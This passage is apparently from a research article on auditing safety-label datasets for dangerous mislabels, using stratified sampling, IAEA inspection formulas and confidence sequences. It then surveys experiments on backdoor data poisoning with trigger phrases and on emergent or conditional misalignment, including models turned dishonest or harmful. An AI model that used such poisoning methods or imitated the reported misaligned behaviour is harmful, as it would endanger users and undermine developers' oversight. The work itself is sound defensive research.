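To estimate the total, the auditors check a random sample in each stratum, multiply the share of dangerous mislabels they find by the size of the stratum, and add up the results. The buyer then has to decide how to divide the checks between the strata. Let stratum h contain N_h labels, of which the auditors check n_h. As long as the samples are small compared with the strata, the variance of the estimate, which is its average squared error, is

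V = Σ N_h² S_h² / n_h

Here S_h is the standard deviation of the individual results in stratum h, counting a dangerous mislabel as 1 and any other label as 0. If a share p_h of the labels are dangerous mislabels, S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which is almost exactly √p_h when such mislabels are rare.

One more check in stratum h lowers the variance by about N_h² S_h² / n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the buyer could improve the estimate by moving a check from the second to the first. At the best allocation, the reduction is therefore the same in every stratum, so n_h is proportional to N_h × S_h. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, derives the same rule for data with one rare class, using the exact variance for a finite population.

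| Stratum | Labels | Dangerous mislabels | S_h | N_h × S_h | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 90 | 0.0669 | 1,339 | 30% |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 10 | 0.0032 | 3,131 | 70% |

The flagged 2 per cent of the lot gets 30 per cent of the checks. The other 70 per cent go to the unflagged stratum because it is so large that even a few mislabels there add a lot of uncertainty.

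With this allocation the variance is (1,339 + 3,131)²/n, or about 20 million/n, where n is the number of checks. A simple random sample has a variance of about 100 million/n, so the stratified audit needs about a fifth as many checks for the same precision. For example, a standard error of 30 mislabels takes about 20,000 checks instead of 100,000. Almost all of the saving comes from checking the flagged stratum more heavily. If the buyer allocated checks in proportion to stratum size, stratification would save less than half of one per cent.

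Neyman allocation is hard to apply here because S_h depends on the mislabel rates, which the buyer does not yet know. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring classifiers in use, because estimating the variances would take many labels. Their method, developed at Amazon, allocates checks to each stratum in proportion to its size and favours suspicious items within the stratum. In most of their tests on six datasets, this combination was more efficient than either technique alone. On a breast cancer dataset, however, choosing items by a badly fitting score, without strata, was only 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling.

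The same can happen in the example. If the buyer splits the checks 30 to 70 but the score captures only ten of the 100 dangerous mislabels, the audit needs about 27 per cent more checks than a simple random sample would.

Even a well-planned estimate does little to bound the worst case. Of the 20,000 checks, about 14,000 fall in the unflagged stratum, and 87 per cent of the time the auditors find none of the ten mislabels there. The estimate for that stratum is then zero, and so is its standard error if the buyer calculates it from the sample. The rest of the time the auditors usually find one, which adds 70 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but a buyer who wants an upper bound has to use the rule of three. After 14,000 clean checks, that bound is about 210 dangerous mislabels in the unflagged stratum alone.

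### Guaranteeing a limit

Suppose the buyer wants any lot with 100 dangerous mislabels to fail with 95 per cent probability, wherever they are in the lot. The classroom excuse that fooled an annotator may also lead the AI model to assign a low risk score, so the capture rate could be anything, including zero.

The best the buyer can do is to check the same fraction of every stratum. To see why, let f_h be the sampling fraction in stratum h and D_h the number of dangerous mislabels there, with D in total. Each mislabel in stratum h escapes with probability 1 − f_h, so the chance that they all escape is very nearly

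(1 − f_1)^D_1 × (1 − f_2)^D_2 × …

This product is largest when all D mislabels are in the stratum with the smallest sampling fraction, f_min, where it equals (1 − f_min)^D. To keep it at or below β, f_min must be at least 1 − β^(1/D). Checking a larger fraction of any other stratum doesn't improve the worst case, so the plan with the fewest checks uses this fraction everywhere. For 100 mislabels and a β of 5 per cent, the fraction is 2.95 per cent. The auditors then check about 590 flagged labels and 28,900 unflagged ones, for the same total of 29,500 as before.

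More elaborate schemes can't improve on this, even if the auditors choose each label based on earlier results. As long as every check is clean, they end up checking some set of n labels. If the 100 mislabels were scattered through the lot at random, the chance that this set contained none of them would depend only on n, not on which labels were in it. Every scheme with n checks therefore has the same chance of missing all the mislabels, averaged over the possible placements, and its chance for the worst placement is at least that high. A simple random sample has the same chance for every placement, so its worst case equals the average. Proofs about the best worst case in survey sampling commonly rely on this kind of symmetry between units, as *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (2026) explains.

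A risk score can help with a guarantee only if the buyer has evidence that it flags a minimum share of the dangerous mislabels. If it always flagged at least half, a lot with 100 dangerous mislabels would have at least 50 in the flagged stratum, and about 1,160 checks there would be enough. A minimum of 10 per cent would still reduce the audit to about 5,200 checks.

But that evidence has to come from dangerous mislabels found without using the score. If auditors found five this way and the score had flagged all five, the buyer could be 95 per cent confident that the capture rate was at least 55 per cent. In the example, finding five by random checks takes about 50,000 checks on average, more than the audit that the score was supposed to replace. A buyer can spread this work over many lots, assuming new mislabels resemble the old ones closely enough for the score to capture them at the same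 rate.

### When some mislabels do more harm

So far every dangerous mislabel has counted the same, but a recipe for a nerve agent could do far more harm than instructions for picking a lock. A buyer who accounts for this difference can save a lot of work without trusting a risk score.

Suppose 5,000 of the million items concern weapons. The buyer judges that a dangerous mislabel among them does 25 times as much harm as one among the other 995,000, so its severity, x, is 25, and the severity of the others is 1. The buyer also sets a harm budget, G, the total harm at which the lot should fail. If G is 250, the lot should fail with ten dangerous mislabels among the weapons items, 250 among the others, or any mixture with the same total harm.

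An equal sampling fraction would have to be high enough to catch ten weapons mislabels, which means checking 26 per cent of the whole lot, or 258,900 labels. The buyer can instead use a different sampling fraction for each severity:

f = 1 − β^(x/G)

With this fraction, a single mislabel of severity x escapes with probability β^(x/G). For several mislabels, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all of them escape is at most β^(total harm/G). If the total harm is at least G, that chance is at most β, however the mislabels are divided between the strata.

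| Stratum | Items | Severity | Sampling fraction | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 5,000 | 25 | 25.9% | 1,294 |
| Everything else | 995,000 | 1 | 1.19% | 11,852 |

The roughly 13,100 checks are a twentieth of the number needed to sample an equal fraction of every stratum. If there are five weapons mislabels and 125 others, for instance, the checks in each stratum have a 22 per cent chance of missing every mislabel there, so the chance of missing all 130 is 5 per cent.

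The rule comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants, but its inspectors cannot measure every container. IAEA (1982), a technical manual, gives the formula with kilograms of material per item in place of severity and a "goal amount" in place of the harm budget. In the manual's example, a uranium fuel plant has 67,730 items in seven strata, and the inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1,500 kilograms are missing. They check 994 items in total, including 470 of the 12,000 feed containers, which hold 20 kilograms each, and 475 of another 47,760 items that hold 5 kilograms each. The second group has four times as many items but almost the same amount of uranium, so it requires almost the same number of checks.

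A diverter could try to avoid detection by taking a little from several strata. If he takes 600 kilograms from each of the two largest and the remaining 300 from three others, he has a 30 per cent chance of going undetected in each of the two large strata, but only a 4.4 per cent chance of going undetected in all five.

The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the diverter picks the strategy most likely to succeed and the inspector picks the sample sizes that minimize that chance of success. The results are practically the same, with 479 and 477 checks in the two large strata. A buyer who has no idea where the mislabels are has to prepare for the same worst case, even though a contractor who mislabels a recipe is presumably not trying to deceive anyone.

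The manual also shows that the cost of a check doesn't affect the allocation, so a buyer of labels can't check fewer weapons items just because weapons experts are expensive. All the harm might be in that stratum, and 1,294 checks are the fewest that would catch it with 95 per cent probability. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the formula slightly overestimates the sample size needed, but never by more than three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

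Its assumptions are harder to meet for labels than for uranium. All items in a stratum are supposed to have the same severity, which is only roughly true even in nuclear plants. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines how variation between items affects the sample size and the chance of detection. If some weapons items in the example had a severity of 50, five of them would use up the harm budget and have a 22 per cent chance of escaping detection. To keep the guarantee, the buyer should use the highest severity in each stratum instead of the average.

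Inspectors' instruments also miss some defects, especially small ones. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) describes a method in which inspectors use a crude instrument on many items and more sensitive ones on smaller samples, and enlarge the sample if the instrument is likely to overlook a defect. For labels, the buyer can divide the sampling fraction by the share of dangerous mislabels that auditors recognise when they see them. If that share is 80 per cent, the weapons stratum needs about 1,620 checks.

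The most doubtful assumption is that harm adds up. The mass of uranium in a container is a physical quantity, and 1,500 kilograms taken from many containers are as useful to a diverter as 1,500 taken from a few. Nobody has measured whether ten weapons mislabels affect a model as much as 250 minor ones. The severities and the budget are therefore policy choices, and how meaningful the guarantee is depends on them.

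Election auditors have a similar problem, because more altered votes can be hidden in a large precinct than in a small one. In *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Rivest (2008) proposes auditing each precinct independently with a probability that depends on its size. The size of a precinct, like the weight of a uranium container, is known before the audit. Using this method on a safety dataset requires knowing the severity of a potential mislabel before the audit too.

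### Sorting by topic instead of by label

The buyer therefore has to decide which items belong in the weapons stratum before anyone has checked them. Annotators often attach a category to each item, but relying on it is risky because a careless annotator who marks a nerve-agent recipe "safe" may well file it under chemistry homework too. If ten such recipes end up in the ordinary stratum, where the auditors check only 1.19 per cent of the items, the auditors have an 89 per cent chance of missing all ten, instead of the planned 5 per cent.

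The topic of the prompt is a safer basis for strata, because the prompt existed before the annotator saw it. The buyer can sort prompts with a keyword list or a topic classifier, or by the collection they came from. They can also sort by annotator or delivery date, since neither depends on the verdict. A topic classifier makes mistakes too, but a few do limited damage. If it puts two of the ten recipes in the wrong stratum, the chance that the audit misses all ten rises from 5 to 9 per cent.

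In a set of verdicts, auditors can safely use the label itself to leave out everything marked "unsafe", because a dangerous mislabel is always marked "safe". If 300,000 of the million labels are "unsafe", the random sample needed for a tolerance count of 100 falls from 29,500 to 20,700. This doesn't work for preference data, because the preferred answer in any pair might be dangerous.

### ATLAS and audits that stop when they are precise enough

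Buyers seldom know in advance how many checks an estimate will take. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) present ATLAS, an algorithm that uses the results so far to choose what to check next and stops once the estimate is precise enough. They designed it for biodiversity credits, which pay landowners according to the wildlife on their land. Cameras photograph the animals, and the payment depends on the species labels. Labelling a cow as a lion can raise the payment considerably, while confusing two common, closely related species hardly matters.

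If auditors check some labels more often than others, a simple count of the errors they find is biased. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each result by one divided by the probability that the auditors would check that label. In the earlier example with 20,000 checks, they check about 30 per cent of the flagged labels and one in 70 of the others, so a dangerous mislabel counts as 3.3 if they find it in the flagged stratum and as 70 in the other. The weighted total is correct on average even if the risk score is useless, provided that every label has some chance of selection.

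When an item's chance of selection is tiny, its weight is enormous, and finding a single mislabel can throw off the estimate. In its tests on mislabel rates, ATLAS therefore selects 30 per cent of its checks at random from all remaining labels and the other 70 per cent by Neyman allocation, using error rates predicted from earlier checks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also sets a minimum selection probability for every item, and uses AI verdicts to decide which items people should judge. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between AI answers, its method needed about 870 human labels to match the precision that the best competing method reached with about 1,100.

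An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate if the auditor fixes the number of checks beforehand. An auditor who instead recalculates the interval after every check and stops when it looks good enough has many chances to stop on a wrong one. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving an interval after each check, with at least a 95 per cent chance that all the intervals contain the true rate.

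ATLAS builds its confidence sequence from imaginary bets. For each possible error rate, it starts with two stakes of one unit each. Before every check, it uses one to bet that the true rate is higher and the other to bet that it is lower. If the candidate rate is the true one, the bets are fair, and a stake placed only on fair bets has at most a one in K chance of ever growing K-fold. ATLAS rules out a rate once either stake has grown about 44-fold. The remaining rates form the 95.5 per cent confidence interval.

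Lin and colleagues tested the ATLAS algorithm on 33,403 animal labels from Kenya that experts had already corrected. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, ATLAS needed a median of 603 checks, while an earlier type of confidence sequence needed 4,021. Most of the difference comes from the better betting method. With the same bets but purely random selection, ATLAS needed 814 checks, so choosing which labels to check reduced the number of checks by only about a quarter.

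The choice can also increase the number of checks needed. When Lin and colleagues reversed the algorithm's ranking of the strata for the first 100 checks, it needed 17 per cent more checks than random selection. When they reversed it throughout, the median number of checks rose to 4,441, against 1,775 for random selection, and 35 of 100 audits had not reached the target after 5,000 checks. The mathematical guarantee still holds, because bad predictions make the intervals narrow more slowly but don't make them wrong.

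Still, 603 checks are too few to bound dangerous mislabels at a rate of 0.01 per cent, or 100 in a million. An interval of plus or minus two points can run from 0 to 4 per cent, or up to 40,000 dangerous mislabels in a lot of a million. The published version of ATLAS also tests candidate rates in steps of 0.05 percentage points, and each step is 500 mislabels in a million, five times the rate to be bounded.

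Finer steps would not solve the problem, because the algorithm needs errors to learn from. Roughly 18 per cent of the Kenyan labels were wrong, judging by the variance that Lin and colleagues report, so 603 checks found a hundred or more errors and showed where they were concentrated. If only 0.01 per cent of labels were dangerously wrong, 603 random checks would find 0.06 of them on average. Choosing which labels to check already helped little in the test set with the fewest errors, a collection of news text in which 1.2 per cent of the labels were wrong. ATLAS needed 281 checks there, compared with 293 for random selection.

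The worst-case proof also covers audits that adapt as they go, so a method that is valid for every possible arrangement of mislabels needs at least about 29,500 clean checks to rule out 100 mislabels in a million. ATLAS would need about 41,000 with random selection, because it limits the size of its bets so that one surprising result can't wipe out a stake. The additional checks let the auditor stop at any time and provide an interval with a lower end as well as an upper one.

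### Trusting an AI model's confidence

Other methods use an AI model to label the data and reserve human experts for items where the model's uncertainty is high. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) shows how to do this with a guarantee. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts then label a random sample, which is used to calculate an upper bound on the errors among items below any given level of uncertainty. The method keeps the model's labels up to the level where this bound reaches a chosen limit, and experts label the rest.

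The share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is then no higher than the limit, with 95 per cent probability. This holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, although experts have to label more. In tests on news articles, misinformation and photographs, with a limit of 5 per cent, the method reduced the number of expert labels needed by between 14 and 60 per cent.

The guarantee limits only the average error, so it has the same weakness as a contract that sets only an overall accuracy. A 5 per cent limit would allow 500 times as many errors as the 100 dangerous mislabels in the example. The errors could also all be on one topic, so a dataset in which every weapons label was wrong would satisfy the guarantee if the other labels were good enough.

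The division of labour makes this worse because, apart from the random sample, experts never see the labels the model is most confident about. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always confidently wrong about one group of items, and they worry that experts would waste their time on another group that the model had labelled correctly. In safety data, the first group might be the recipes with a classroom excuse. They suggest adjusting the uncertainty scores separately for different clusters of items, which raised the saving on one set of news articles from about 14 to 17 per cent. For a rare type of error, however, the sample used to make the adjustment would contain hardly any examples.

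*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides a weaker guarantee. Its method limits the expected share of errors among the AI labels it accepts, so the share in a particular dataset can exceed the limit as long as the average over many datasets does not. In a test on difficult mathematics problems with a limit of 5 per cent, the average error share was 4.72 per cent. A buyer of safety labels needs protection against a single bad dataset, which a limit on the average doesn't provide.

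The method of Candès and colleagues could be made stricter, because the user decides what counts as an error and how much each error counts. A buyer could count only dangerous mislabels and set the limit at 0.01 per cent, and the proof would still hold. But the upper bound comes from the experts' random sample, and by the rule of three, a sample with no dangerous mislabels must contain about 30,000 labels to support that limit. Only after those 30,000 checks could the buyer save work by accepting labels the model is confident about.

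## Experiments on how many bad examples it takes to damage a model

Every sample size so far has depended on a tolerance that the buyer picked. Training experiments can replace some of that guesswork. Researchers mix a known number of bad examples into clean data, train a model and test how it behaves. Some results suggest that a fixed number of bad examples does damage in a dataset of any size, while others suggest that the damage depends on their share of the dataset. For a buyer with a million labels, the first can mean 11,900 checks and the second 29.

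### A fixed number of planted documents

Most of this research concerns poisoning, which means deliberately planting bad training data. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In earlier experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share is the right thing to measure.

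The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. In the largest model's training data, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text.

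A tolerance count of 250 means checking about 1.2 per cent of any large lot. The finite-lot formula gives 118 labels for a lot of 10,000 and about 11,900 for a lot of 1,000,000. If the ordinary documents in the largest dataset were about as long as the planted ones, the dataset held about 155 million documents, and auditors would have to check 1.8 million of them. With a tolerance rate of 0.1 per cent instead, they would have to check about 3,000.

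The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents. If 150 were enough to damage a model, an audit designed for 250 would accept a lot containing 150 of them about 17 per cent of the time. A cautious buyer would design the audit for 100 and check 2.95 per cent of the lot.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to what a buyer of safety labels receives. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful questions whenever the trigger appeared, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Their fitted curve implies that a hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about three.

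The trigger made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German. The switch worked more than 80 per cent of the time once the data held between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned examples make up 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest.

Training settings affected the number of bad examples needed to damage the model more than dataset size did. A higher learning rate makes each example change the model more. When the team raised it sixteenfold in the 1,000-example dataset, the number needed fell from 90 to 20. In a lot of a million examples, a tolerance count of 90 requires 32,700 checks and a count of 20 requires 139,000, so a contractor can't work out how many examples to check without knowing how the developer will train.

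The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour they teach. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden calls to its tools. In 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. It often worked with about 1,000 or more, and near the boundary the outcome depended on the random seed. Success showed no steady relation to the share of examples that were poisoned. This supports the use by Souly and colleagues of the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but the number needed here was several times higher than in their work.

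### Experiments that report a share

Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually report percentages. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance that suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money.

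Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, then tested each model with 44 questions. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong in the case of health advice, and when three quarters were in the case of computer code. They caution that these figures are not a lower bound.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples covering code, finance, health and law, with between 10 and 90 per cent of the answers incorrect. Their account of the lower end is contradictory, so the study is weak support for any particular tolerance. In the abstract, they report that 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data badly damaged performance in the subject but not moral alignment. They call both effects insignificant in the results section, then describe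 a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs in the discussion. In a figure caption, they put the first noticeable change in alignment above 75 per cent.

A buyer who still accepted 10 per cent as the limit would need only 29 clean checks, whatever the size of the lot, and almost all buyers check more than that. But both studies kept the dataset at 6,000 examples, so the share and the number of bad examples rose together, and 10 per cent meant 600 examples. If the damage depends on the number rather than the share, a buyer would need about 5,000 clean checks to rule out 600 bad examples in a lot of a million.

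To separate the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share, an experiment has to vary the size of the dataset as well. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that generate images. One model was trained on 7.94 million images, of which 96,000, or 1.2 per cent, were unsafe. Another was trained on a million images that included the same 96,000, which raised the share to 9.6 per cent. Given 9,000 prompts designed to draw out unsafe images and 1,000 safe prompts, the first model produced unsafe images 20.6 per cent of the time and the second 26.2 per cent. When the share stayed at 1.2 per cent and the dataset shrank from eight million images to one million, the rate of unsafe images produced hardly changed.

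Each model trained for the same number of steps, so the second saw each unsafe image about eight times as often. To check whether this repetition explained the result, Friedrich and colleagues doubled the length of a training run with 0.6 per cent unsafe images. The rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent, so the share of unsafe images seems to have determined it.

One likely reason for the difference is that clean data counteracts some kinds of poison but not others. Ordinary text doesn't show what to do after an invented trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the poisoned examples. But every harmless picture trains the model against a general tendency to draw violent ones. If this is right, correct labels on similar examples help offset a dangerous mislabel, while the million labels on other subjects matter little.

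Friedrich's results also show no safe threshold. The model trained without any unsafe images still produced them 16.6 per cent of the time, and each larger share of unsafe data raised the rate. A buyer whose model behaves this way has to decide how much extra harm to accept. If the buyer accepts the harm caused by 1.2 per cent bad data, the audit has to check 249 examples and find no bad ones.

Other experiments found that a small share of bad examples can damage a model. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed misaligned medical examples into 10,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models became noticeably less honest when 2 per cent of the examples, or roughly 200, were misaligned. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports substantial dishonesty when the share was 1 to 5 per cent.

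By contrast, Rosser and Lee found no misalignment at a similar dose in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and tried to filter out the bad ones. The best filter left 163 bad examples among 6,000, or 2.7 per cent, and the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. A weaker filter left 1,417 bad examples, and 2.65 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. A test of honesty may detect damage at lower doses than the standard questions, which cover topics such as ruling the world.

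### Damage that standard tests miss

Good answers to standard questions are weak evidence that a model is undamaged. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the data, were all poisonous, and the rest were harmless. None of the models gave misaligned answers to general questions. But when GPT-4o had trained on 20 per cent poisonous recipes, 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user who was bored on a road trip.

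They got a similar result by mixing insecure computer code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent on the standard questions. When the models had to answer the same questions in a format that resembled code, the rate at 20 per cent insecure code was 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up only 5 per cent of the data.

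This casts doubt on the lenient threshold for computer code in the earlier GPT-4o experiments, because none of the test questions Wang and colleagues used called for code. Their threshold for health advice is less affected, since more than a fifth of the questions were about health. The team also found a warning sign when 5 per cent of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. An internal feature of the model that they associate with toxic characters had become more active. A tolerance of 5 per cent requires 59 checks, twice as many as a tolerance of 10 per cent, but no one has shown that hidden damage starts at 5 per cent.

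The fish recipes also show that the overall share of bad examples can be misleading. At most 30 per cent of the dataset was bad, but every fish recipe in it was. Similarly, a safety dataset could have a very low overall rate of dangerous mislabels even if every label on poisonous gas was wrong. If damage depends on the share of bad examples within a subject, the buyer should also set a tolerance for each subject.

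### How far poison stands in for honest mistakes

An attacker plants examples that all train the model toward the same behavior. Honest mislabels are usually more varied, and correct labels on similar questions surround them. Souly and colleagues included as many harmful questions with refusals as poisoned examples in each of their fine-tuning sets. The models still refused harmful questions without the trigger, because the correct refusals were enough to preserve that behavior and the trigger let the models tell the two kinds of question apart.

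So 250 is probably too strict for mislabels that have nothing in common, but it may be about right for mislabels with a shared cause. If the classroom excuse from the first section fools every annotator, they will label every recipe with that excuse "safe" and every recipe without it "unsafe". The excuse would then work much like a trigger, though nobody planned it.

Something like this has happened by accident in a real preference dataset. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Before preference training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards it often complied, but only when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

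Xiao and Aranguri ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely each resembled the change in the model's behaviour. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the training reduced harmful compliance by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78 per cent.

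This experiment is the closest to the buyer's problem, but the match is not close. The 30,000 pairs are 8 per cent of the dataset. If all of them were dangerous mislabels, a random audit would catch one with 37 checks, but many probably were not. The highest-ranked examples include a poem mocking a public figure's looks, which could be acceptable under some policies and not others. AI models had written the answers, and removing the data from the worst four of the twenty models reduced harmful compliance by 84 per cent. Goodfire's result shows that unplanned labels can weaken refusals in a patterned way, but it does not show that a few hundred such labels would be enough to do so.

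Direct experiments on flipped labels don't establish how many it takes to damage a model either. *RLTHF* (2025) had a model recheck the labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and the model judged a quarter of them wrong. Training on the original labels still improved answers slightly, and training on the corrected labels improved them more. These results measure average answer quality, which could rise even if the model became more dangerous on a rare subject.

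*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who tries to damage a model by flipping as few preference labels as possible. Honest annotators don't choose their errors this way, so it would take at least as many accidental mislabels to do the same damage, and possibly far more.

The mathematics of preference training gives some idea of when a flipped label matters. The usual Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score, and the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. If a share q of very similar pairs carries the wrong label, the best-fitting difference in favour of the safe answer is

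ln((1 − q)/q)

With 1 per cent of the labels wrong, the difference is 4.6, and with 10 per cent it is 2.2. It reaches zero at 50 per cent, and beyond that the model prefers the dangerous answer. One flipped label among thirty similar pairs therefore weakens the preference for refusing but doesn't reverse it. If the lot has only three pairs on a subject, two flipped labels are enough to reverse it. Real models also learn from less similar examples, so each subject is less isolated than the formula implies.

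*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified model in which every training example bears on one of many separate components. When examples are plentiful, each component receives many good and bad ones, and their effects average out. When examples are scarce, most components receive no bad examples and a few receive exactly one, so the damage is confined to those few. This supports the worry about thinly covered topics, but it is a theorem about an idealised model and doesn't show that a language model would memorise a single wrong label on poisonous gas.

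### Which examples do the damage, and how few can repair it

Even bad examples of the same kind differ in their effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no good advice mixed in. About 45 per cent of the model's answers to test questions were then misaligned. The researchers estimated each example's influence from how it would change the model during training, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again on the rest.

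When the team removed a random fifth of the examples, the rate of misalignment hardly changed. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Training on 5 per cent of the examples, about 295, produced as much misalignment as training on the full set. Training on 1 per cent, or 59 examples, did not produce as much when the model saw each example only once. But when the team repeated the most influential 1 per cent to keep the amount of training constant, it produced most of the effect.

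An auditor can't easily recognise the influential examples. WildGuard, a classifier that scores text for harmfulness, identified them less well than the influence estimates did. Paulo and colleagues also found that the ranking depended on the model. For career and education advice, examples' influence on one model was sometimes negatively correlated with their influence on another. A buyer who weights mislabels by severity, as in the harm budget described earlier, can base the weights on how dangerous the content is but not on how much each example will affect the model.

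Rosser and Lee's tests of filters also show that leaving fewer bad examples in the data does not always mean less misalignment. One filter left 1,751 bad examples, and 12 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Another left 1,942, but 6 per cent of answers were misaligned. Rosser and Lee also tried to remove several ordinary habits from a model, such as bold type and balanced political answers, by deleting the training examples that seemed responsible. This worked reliably only for refusal, which suggests that refusals depend on identifiable examples more than most behaviour does. The labels on those examples are therefore worth checking.

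A model's refusals are also easy to break when the fine-tuning data contains no correct refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on database queries, and it then complied with 18.5 per cent of harmful requests. Adding 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and no trigger, raised this to 96.7 per cent. When they used mathematics data instead of database queries, the same addition raised compliance from 7.6 to 93.6 per cent. But a safety dataset contains thousands of refusals, so 100 mislabels there would probably do less damage.

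The repair took even fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to choose one harmful question with a refusal from a set of 256, and trained the damaged Llama model on that example ten times. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 96.7 per cent to zero, and it kept its skill with database queries. Zhang and colleagues used ten examples to repair GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's interface requires at least ten. Wang and colleagues likewise removed nearly all the measured misalignment from a GPT-4o model with about 120 examples of secure code.

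One reason to audit a dataset, even when a damaged model is easy to repair, is that repair can leave hidden damage. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled code. Repair with the single refusal also removed a planted trigger from Llama 3 8B, but on Mistral 7B the trigger still worked 18 per cent of the time.

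The order of training also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. No later clean data can offset bad examples in the last lot a model trains on. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training, and a buyer could do the same by setting a lower tolerance count for those lots.

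### Turning damage into a tolerance

No study has measured how much harm a few accidental mislabels do to a model. Such an experiment would be difficult because fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 21 runs in which seven chat models were trained on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Compliance with harmful requests rose in every run, by a median of 22 percentage points.

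Among three runs that differed only in their random seed, the highest and lowest results were typically 5 points apart for a given model and dataset, and the largest gap was 26. A 5-point gap among three runs suggests a standard deviation of about 3 points, so researchers would need roughly 140 runs with the mislabels and 140 without to detect a one-point effect reliably. Small effects are also hard to attribute in real data with nothing planted in it. *Concept Influence* reports that harmful outputs rose by about 2 per cent when Qwen2.5-7B trained on Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Without a clean version of the same data, nobody can tell how much of that rise came from bad examples.

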